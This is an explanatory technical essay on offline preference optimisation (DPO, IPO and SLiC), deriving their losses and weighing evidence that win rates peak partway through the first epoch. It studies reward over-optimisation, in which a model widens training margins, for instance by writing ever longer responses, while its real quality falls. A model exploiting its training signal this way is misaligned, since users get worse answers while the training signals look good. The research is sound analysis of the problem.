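# Why offline preference optimisation can make a language model worse before one pass over the data is complete, and how to detect it early

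## How a model is trained on a fixed set of preferences

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model to give answers that people like better. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, and record which answer in each pair a human or another model preferred. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. It uses only this fixed collection, and the model writes no new answers during training.

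*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually called DPO. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on learning from human feedback, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. DPO is attractive mostly for its low cost and simplicity. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's answers can get worse before training has used every pair once. Any explanation of this has to start from what the loss function rewards.

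### The starting model and the pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In practice, code adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

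Before training on preferences, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model to imitate good example answers by making those answers as probable as possible. They then make two copies of the resulting model. They continue training one, the policy $\pi_\theta$, and freeze the other, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

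Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). In the recipe of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, the fine-tuned model itself writes both responses and people label them. Real projects often reuse public data instead. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large model. No matching fine-tuned model was available, so Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used about 64,000 human judgements on summaries that several other models had written of Reddit posts. They noted a drawback, which is that such text may differ a lot from what the model in training would write.

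Data of this sort is *offline*, meaning that it is collected before training and does not change as the policy changes. *On-policy* data consists of responses sampled from the current policy. Pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model are on-policy at the start of training and become more outdated with every update.

### From preferences to a reward

To learn from comparisons one needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

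$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

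The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. Then they let the policy write responses, score them with the reward model, and update the policy to earn more reward without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

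The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The quantity in the brackets is the *log-ratio* of a response. It is positive if the trained policy makes the response likelier than the other policy does, negative if it makes it less likely, and 0 if the two give it equal probability. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the trained policy generates, so it is 0 when the policies agree and positive otherwise. For a sense of scale, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tried KL targets between 3 and 12 for whole responses when they trained a model by reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews.

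The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy may drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model by solving the objective above on paper. Take a single prompt. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one average, of each response's reward minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

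$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This almost has the form of a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, smallest when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

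$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A larger $\beta$ changes the probabilities less.

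Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Write $h(y)$ for a response's log-ratio and $\Delta$ for what is left, the *margin*:

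$$\Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the observed preference is then $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Putting the trainable policy in place of the ideal one and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

A response's *implicit reward* is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. DPO fits these rewards to the preference pairs in the same way that RLHF fits a reward model.

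The gradient for each pair pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so $\Delta = 0$, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is one half. The push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reported that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

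*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. This result covers only the optimal policy, so it does not describe actual models, which are partway through training on a finite number of pairs.

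### IPO and SLiC in the same notation

Other functions of $\Delta$ can also serve as the loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several methods amount to different choices of convex function, each a smooth or piecewise substitute for counting the pairs that the policy orders wrongly.

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues, who worried that DPO can overfit when preferences are nearly deterministic. It replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance to a target margin:

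$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss is the same whether the margin overshoots it or falls short by the same amount. They write $\tau$ where this formula has $\beta$. Tang and colleagues, and also Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, write the loss as $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$, which puts the target at $1/\beta$, or 10 for the same $\beta$. Two papers that report "IPO with $\beta = 0.1$" may therefore have trained towards margins that differ by a factor of two.

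SLiC, sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta\Delta).$$

The loss falls linearly as $\Delta$ increases and is zero once $\Delta$ reaches $1/\beta$, so a pair that has reached the required margin stops contributing. The original version by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues compared the raw log-probabilities of the two responses without a reference policy, and added a separate term that rewarded the model for keeping good example answers probable. Later comparisons tend to drop that term and add a reference policy, which gives the form above.

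For $\beta = 0.1$, with IPO's target at 5, the three losses take these values:

| Margin Δ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 225 | 0 |

The columns have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. From top to bottom, DPO's loss keeps falling, IPO's falls and then rises, and SLiC's levels off.

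### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the preferred response in one pair has a log-ratio of +1 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −4. The preferred response is now $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected response is only about 1.8% as probable as it was. Both changes are in the desired direction. The margin is $1 - (-4) = 5$, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 5) = -\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$.

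If the log-ratios are instead −6 for the preferred response and −11 for the rejected one, the margin is again $-6 - (-11) = 5$ and the loss is again 0.474. But the preferred response has now fallen to $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, of its reference probability, and the rejected response has fallen to under 0.002% of its own.

The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. The other two losses do not distinguish the cases either. The IPO loss is 0, its minimum, for both policies, and the SLiC loss is 0.5 for both. Since probabilities sum to 1, the probability that the two responses lost in the second case has moved to other responses, and this pair contains no information about whether those responses are good.

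The margin is also relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the rejected response $e^8$ times the probability of the preferred one, a margin of 5 still leaves the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states that, under IPO, a pair remains in the wrong order even at zero loss if the reference policy's bias towards the rejected response exceeds the target margin.

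### Steps, epochs and the judging of quality

Training runs in *steps*. At each step the optimiser takes a small group of pairs, a *batch*, computes the average gradient of the loss on it and changes the model's weights slightly. An *epoch* is one pass through all the pairs. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained with batches of 32; at that size an epoch over 64,000 pairs takes about 2,000 steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training, which lets researchers later test the model as it was at that point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues examined four intermediate checkpoints within a single epoch as well as the final one.

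The usual test at a checkpoint is the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed alternative. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. They also checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human raters. In one comparison, it agreed with the humans on 67% of verdicts, and the humans agreed with each other on 65%. Two win rates are comparable only if they use the same judge and the same comparison responses.

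Sampling and judging a model's responses takes more work than computing the loss on held-out pairs, but the loss can miss changes in what the model writes. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) sets two requirements for an evaluation: it should score a response higher when raters are more likely to prefer it, and it should weight each response by how often the model produces it. The paper proves that only win rate, or a version of it that applies an increasing function to the preference probabilities, meets both. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second requirement because the model may rarely write the responses in those pairs. The proof covers only evaluations based on preferences, not those based on correctness, such as checking a sum. The policy with log-ratios of −6 and −11 orders its pair correctly by implicit reward and has the same loss as the healthy policy,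 even though it has become much less likely to write either response. Finding out what it writes instead requires sampling from it.

When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the ranking loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspected the cause was text from other models in the pairs. The falling loss would not have led them to the best checkpoint, which they chose by having a separate ranking model judge the outputs of different checkpoints. That checkpoint reached a win rate of 83% against human-written summaries, compared with 45% for the fine-tuned model they had started from.

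Before direct methods existed, RLHF had a related problem called *over-optimisation*. When a policy was trained against a learned reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while the true quality of its responses first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and plotting its score against the KL divergence from the starting policy. DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model to exploit, so for these methods over-optimisation means that the training loss improves while the policy's own responses get worse.

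## Evidence that quality falls before the first pass ends

Most of the evidence for this kind of over-optimisation comes from one 2024 experiment. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts, saved checkpoints during the epoch, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries from each checkpoint.

### The 2024 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They first fine-tuned each model on summarisation data, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model and loss, for a total of 63 runs.

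The other settings stayed the same. Each step used 128 pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of an update, rose linearly to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first 150 steps. To test a checkpoint, the researchers had it summarise 256 held-out posts, sampling directly from the model's probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the one in the dataset. They randomised the order of the two summaries because such judges tend to favour one position.

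One set of results compares finished models. Runs with a smaller β ended at a higher KL divergence, and win rate rose with KL before falling. Gao et al. found a similar curve for RLHF, but each point on this one is a separate run, so it can't show when any particular run was at its best.

For that, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the share of the epoch completed. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9B runs had their best win rate in the first 25% of the epoch. After that, win rate fell while KL went on rising. The 1B and 2.8B models also tended to get worse after the first quarter. (The caption for these smaller models links the decline to "a low KL budget", which read literally would mean the tightly constrained runs. The main text links it to wide budgets, so the authors almost certainly mean runs with a small β.)

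DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. Models trained with IPO ended at a lower KL for the same β and over-optimised less. Under the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models did, reached only low win rates, and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to decline, and when trained with IPO it declined little or not at all.

Growing response length may explain part of the decline in quality, but not all of it. Models trained with DPO tend to write longer and longer responses, so Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8B runs with a length penalty. The penalty changed the win rate reached at a given KL, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and they thought the penalty might even have made over-optimisation worse. They also found that the log-ratios of a model's own summaries followed length more closely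 in the smaller models than in the larger ones.

The evidence so far comes from one dataset and one family of models. The researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues with DPO and SLiC. Across values of β, they again saw over-optimisation as KL grew. This supports the hump on a second dataset and a second model, but they compared win rate only with KL and gave no curves over the epoch, so we can't tell whether the Gemma models peaked early.

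### Win rate as a function of distance

Gao et al. had described over-optimisation in RLHF with a short formula, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their win rates:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient in the loss. For small $d$ the bracket is large and positive, so $R$ rises as the policy moves away from its starting point. The logarithm grows with $d$ and eventually makes $R$ fall.

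The position of the peak follows from setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, to zero:

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

$R$ returns to zero when the bracket is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e \approx 2.7$ times the value of $d at the peak. Since $d$ is the square root of KL, the KL at this point is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. $R$ is also zero at $d = 0$, where the policy still equals the reference. A fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons before any preference training, so $R$ is best read as the gain over the starting model.

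The fit had about half the root mean square error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall with distance, but they provide little evidence for or against the logarithm. The choice of curve matters for extrapolation. If a model peaks at a KL of 25, Gao et al.'s formula puts it back at its starting quality at a KL of about 185. A quadratic in $d$ that starts at zero returns to zero at twice the peak distance, which is a KL of 100.

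The formula also has no term for training time. If quality depends on distance from the reference policy, a run starts to decline when its KL divergence passes the peak, and how early in the epoch this happens depends on how fast the policy moves away from the reference. A small β or a high learning rate would make it happen sooner. The 25% figure would then be specific to these runs, and other runs shouldn't be expected to match it.

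### How well the experiment locates the peak

The 25% figure largely reflects when the checkpoints were saved, so it is not a precise measurement of the turning point. Rafailov and colleagues describe four "uniform" intermediate checkpoints. If these were evenly spaced strictly inside the epoch, they would fall at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. But they also refer to 25%, which suggests a checkpoint every quarter, with the fourth at or near the end. Either way, the first checkpoint came after 20% to 25% of the data, and in most of the loosely constrained runs it was the best of the four.

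If win rate has a single peak and the first checkpoint is the best one, the true peak can lie anywhere between the start of training and the second checkpoint, which covers the first 40% or 50% of the epoch. A model that peaked after 10% of the data could produce the same plot as one that peaked after 35%.

An epoch over 92,000 pairs at 128 per step takes about 719 steps, so the quarter mark falls at about step 180, only 30 steps after the learning-rate warm-up ended. With checkpoints at every fifth of the epoch, the first would fall at step 144, during the warm-up. The learning rate averaged half its full value during the warm-up, so the first 180 steps were equivalent to about 105 at the full rate. If the rate then stayed constant, the whole epoch was equivalent to about 644 full-rate steps, and the first quarter of the data accounted for only about 16% of the training.

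The decline may therefore have begun soon after the updates reached full size. Every run used the same learning rate and warm-up, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of pairs seen from that of the size of the updates. Repeating the experiment with half the learning rate would help test the distance view, which predicts that quality would peak later in the epoch.

A five-point drop in win rate between two checkpoints of one run could easily be chance. With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/256}$, or about 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±6 points. For the difference between two checkpoints, the interval is almost ±9 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat narrower if both do well on the same posts. Picking the best checkpoint after the fact also adds bias. If five checkpoints were equally good, the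 luckiest would still appear about 3.6 points better than it was, and the model would seem to have declined after it. Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed and reported no error bars, because they preferred to use their compute to try more configurations.

That choice makes the overall pattern more convincing than any single curve. If quality were flat across five checkpoints, the first would score best in about one run in five, and the chance of it scoring best in six or more of ten independent runs would be about 0.6%. The runs were not fully independent, since they all used the same 256 posts, but sharing posts gives no obvious reason for the earliest checkpoint to score best. The relation with KL also supports this pattern and draws on many more measurements. There is therefore fairly good evidence that weakly constrained runs on this dataset peaked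 in the first half of the epoch, but poor evidence that they peaked a quarter of the way through.

The choice of judge raises a further doubt, because people labelled the pairs but GPT-4 judged the results. A model could move steadily towards what the human raters liked and still lose points where GPT-4 disagreed with them. The 2024 experiment can't rule this out.

### Training curves since 2024

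Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They again used Reddit summaries, but the same "golden" reward model chose the preferred summary in each pair and scored the trained models, so disagreement between labeller and judge can't explain a decline in their runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model than Pythia, for two epochs and repeated each run with three random seeds.

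With β at 0.01, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL increased, as did two variants, one with an added fine-tuning term and another with a length penalty. It isn't clear whether the percentage refers to one epoch or to the whole two-epoch run. If it's the whole run, the peak came 60–80% of the way through the first epoch. Either way, the decline began before the first pass ended, which makes this the best confirmation of the 2024 result so far.

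This confirmation may not extend to other settings, because the dataset is again TL;DR and the clearest declines occurred under a very weak constraint (β = 0.01). Nguyen and colleagues used β = 0.05, which they describe as standard, for their experiments on dialogue and instruction-following. Their remedy, which gives each pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, kept win rate rising or level into the second epoch.

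In an experiment at the AI company Cohere, win rate fell after about half an epoch. The reported peaks range from a quarter of an epoch to half or possibly more, which is consistent with the turning point depending on how fast a run changes the model. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of current frontier models.

### How much improvement the data can support

A different line of work asks how much a given number of comparisons can improve a model at all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

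$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The model is kept simple on purpose, treating rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution and a prompt as a random set of possible answers.

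The limit is the smaller of two bounds. First, a policy that stays within a KL of $K$ can shift only so much probability towards good responses, and if rewards are normally distributed, their average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data does not distinguish among the remaining responses. At best, a policy can pick the highest of roughly $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum of $n$ such draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

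To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on these labels for one pass. Each small model chose the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the large model's score for that response was taken as the true reward. The best true reward obtained this way grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, the predicted form. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. A statistical test did not clearly favour either of the first two for this model, but it favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger ones.

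If the attainable gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the first quarter of the Reddit experiment's 92,000 pairs supports about 94% of the gain that the full set supports. The remaining 69,000 pairs would add very little, so we should expect an early plateau even from a method that works well. This estimate is rough because it ignores a constant in the fitted curves.

Extra comparisons never lower the limit, so they can't explain a decline on their own. But the formula also suggests how far a policy should move. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$, and warn that a faster increase risks over-optimisation. Between the first quarter of the Reddit data and the end, $\log M$ grows by 14%, from about 10.0 to 11.4. If a loosely constrained policy's KL keeps climbing, it may well grow faster than that.

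It is still unclear whether this applies to DPO. Aouad and colleagues tested reward models by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy. They did not train a policy with DPO, and they list policy training as future work.

### Runs without a visible decline

The 6.9B model trained with IPO is the clearest exception within the 2024 experiment. IPO may produce better responses at a given distance from the reference policy, or it may not have taken the model far enough to reach the declining part of the curve. If the second explanation is right, DPO with a larger β would avoid the decline just as well, and quality would also decline under IPO with a small enough β. This explanation is plausible because IPO ended at lower KL for the same β, but it can't fully account for the results, since the 1B model trained with IPO still declined.

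Tightly constrained runs are also partial exceptions to the early decline. Rafailov and colleagues tie the early peak mainly to weak constraints, and a model that hardly changes during training has little opportunity to get worse, though it may not improve much either. The absence of a decline in these runs is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example. Thomson Reuters built its models from open-weight Qwen models, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. The team used DPO in two stages before a final round of reinforcement learning. The first stage took 382 steps and aimed at broad improvements. The second took 67 steps and trained the model to do research with search tools.

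They compared the model before and after both stages on tasks kept out of DPO training. For each prompt they sampled several responses, scored them, and calculated the expected best score among $k$ responses. With $k = 1$ this is the average score. With larger $k$ it also shows whether the model can still produce a range of good answers. The model after DPO scored higher for every $k$ they tried, in all four groups of tasks: summarisation, varied queries, the quality of citations, and questions about the model's own identity. If DPO had narrowed the model to a few safe answers, one would expect the model's advantage to disappear as $k$ grew.

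This shows that DPO can improve a large model, but a checkpoint from halfway through training might have scored higher still. The training curves that Chen and colleagues plot can't rule this out, because they show the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the margin, all of which can improve while the responses get worse.

Chen and colleagues also took several precautions in training. They added a fine-tuning term to the loss. In the second stage, to preserve what the model had learned in the first, they strengthened the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, lowered the learning rate and stopped after one epoch. They had chosen the first-stage data through a search that trained models on many mixtures and scored the results. The chosen mixture reached 0.70 on the measure that guided the search, compared with 0.20 for a mixture assembled by hand. A run selected this way is likely to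 be among those that end well, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary runs decline.

### Worse than the peak, or worse than at the start

"Getting worse" can mean that a model falls below its own best checkpoint or below the model training started from. In the first case, the developer loses part of the improvement but could recover it by using an earlier checkpoint. In the second, the developer would have done better to skip preference training.

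The within-epoch curves of Rafailov and colleagues are evidence that a model can become worse than it was a few hundred steps earlier, because they compare each checkpoint with the summaries in the dataset and the win rate falls. The model may still be much better than it was when training began. By their fitted formula, it would lose its whole gain only at about seven times the KL at its peak, or four times if the quadratic in $d$ fits better.

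A model can still do well after a full epoch. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on the Anthropic dialogues for one epoch at β = 0.05, and GPT-4 chose its responses over the preferred responses in the data 71% of the time. An earlier checkpoint might have done even better.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) states that DPO may leave a model worse than it was initially. This claim appears in the introduction and is based on earlier work, not a new measurement.

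More direct evidence comes from models trained to use software tools. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO runs with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One run improved results in the airline, retail and banking tasks. In another, the banking score fell to 0.01. In a third, the model lost abilities in airline and retail that it had before training. But these results come from separate finished runs, so they don't show whether the damaged models had been better earlier in training.

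A model can also become worse than it was at the start for reasons other than training too long. In the same project, an earlier model learned from preference pairs that lacked a block of instructions it later received in use. Its average reward fell from 0.349 before training to 0.296 after. Stopping sooner might have limited the damage, but the researchers traced it to the mismatch and added the missing instructions to the next set of pairs.

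## The view that margins are pushed too far

One explanation for the decline is that DPO keeps widening the margin after it is wide enough. In October 2023, the year before the within-epoch curves appeared, Azar and colleagues argued that on ordinary preference data the margin that minimises DPO's loss is infinite whatever β is, so β can't hold the policy near the reference. They designed IPO to remove this flaw.

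### One comparison looks like certainty

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 70% of the time. With many judgements of this pair, the average DPO loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

where Δ is the margin of A over B. This is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, which gives $\Delta = \ln(0.7/0.3)/\beta \approx 0.85/\beta$. The best margin is 8.5 at β = 0.1 and 1.7 at β = 0.5, so a larger β does restrain the policy.

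But preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair. If that judgement favours A, as it will with 70% probability, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. This falls with every increase in Δ, so no finite margin minimises it. In the limit the policy never writes B, whether β is 0.1 or 100. It likewise never writes A if the judgement favours B.

IPO behaves differently on the same pair. These are the best margins for each loss, with IPO's target at 1/(2β):

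| Loss | Many judgements, 70% for A | One judgement, for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 8.5 | infinite |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 1.7 | infinite |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| IPO, β = 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

IPO is still overconfident after one judgement, but only by a factor of 2.5, and its errors average out over many similar pairs. At β = 0.1, the target is +5 for the 70% of labels that favour A and −5 for the other 30%, so the mean is 2, the correct value.

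Azar and colleagues traced the difference to how each method scores a preference probability $q$. DPO in effect uses $\log(q/(1-q))$, which has no upper limit. This score rises more when $q$ goes from 98% to 99% (0.70) than when it goes from 50% to 60% (0.41). When $q$ reaches 1 the reward is infinite, and no finite KL penalty can outweigh it. IPO uses $q$ itself, which can't exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats this argument and states that IPO resolves over-optimisation in DPO. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the 1B model trained with IPO also declined.

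The argument also suggests why RLHF might be less affected. A reward model trained on single judgements should also learn infinite rewards, but in practice it underfits and its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### Why a single pass is a puzzle

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible responses and three comparisons between them. They trained for 18,000 steps with batches of nine, so each comparison came up about 54,000 times. DPO put all the probability on the winning response at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the regularisation was strong.

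During a first pass, however, the policy has not yet trained on the next pair, so it can't have memorised that pair's label. The usual kind of overfitting therefore can't explain a decline that begins after a quarter or half of the data.

New pairs also limit the margin in a way that repeated pairs don't. Suppose many pairs differ in the same respect, for instance because one response is longer, and raters favour the longer response in 70% of them. The same weights produce the margins on all these pairs, so the margins tend to move together. If they all equal Δ, the average push towards a wider margin is

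$$\beta\,\big[0.7\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) - 0.3\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big] = \beta\,\big[0.7 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

At β = 0.1 this reaches zero at a margin of 8.5 and then reverses. The 30% of pairs with the opposite label make the optimum finite again, as repeated judgements of a single pair do. The argument for an infinite margin therefore applies literally to repeated training on the same pairs, or to features on which raters almost never disagree.

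A policy can still exaggerate a general pattern in one pass. An update on one pair also changes the margins on pairs the policy has not yet trained on, so the policy can learn whatever pattern tends to separate preferred from rejected responses and exaggerate it further with every batch. A margin of 8.5 is finite, but it may be far larger than any one pattern can produce.

To see how this could go wrong, take an invented model that stops with a probability of 30% after each sentence. Its responses average 3.3 sentences. In a typical pair, the preferred response has four sentences and the rejected one has two. Now let training lower the stopping probability to 10%. Each decision to continue becomes 0.9/0.7 times as likely, a log-ratio of 0.25. The preferred response contains two more such decisions, so the margin grows by 0.5. (Each response stops once, so the stopping terms cancel.)

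At β = 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair falls only from 0.693 to 0.668 and the push is almost as strong as before, but the model's own responses now average ten sentences. Even a model that never ended its responses would gain a margin of only 0.71 this way. At this β, the opposite labels in 30% of pairs would halt the change only at a margin of 8.5, so they never would. They would halt it only if β were above about 1.2.

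In a real model, many other features would contribute to the margin, so length would have a less extreme effect. But the example shows how a policy could get worse on its first pass without memorising anything. The labels correctly favour somewhat longer responses, and a small β lets training make responses much too long.

### Length as an easy way to widen margins

Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after the win rate stopped improving.

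To see how closely the implicit reward follows length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts from each checkpoint and fitted a straight line:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon.$$

Here $|y|$ is the response length, γ is the fitted slope and ε is the part that length doesn't explain. They then compared $R^2$, the share of the variation that length accounts for. It was much higher for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and at every size it was higher under a tighter KL constraint. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies more on simple features.

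This regression is weaker evidence than it looks that training taught the policy to favour longer responses. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and on the policy's own samples each token adds a positive amount on average, because KL divergence can't be negative. Longer samples would therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even if training had taught the policy nothing about length.

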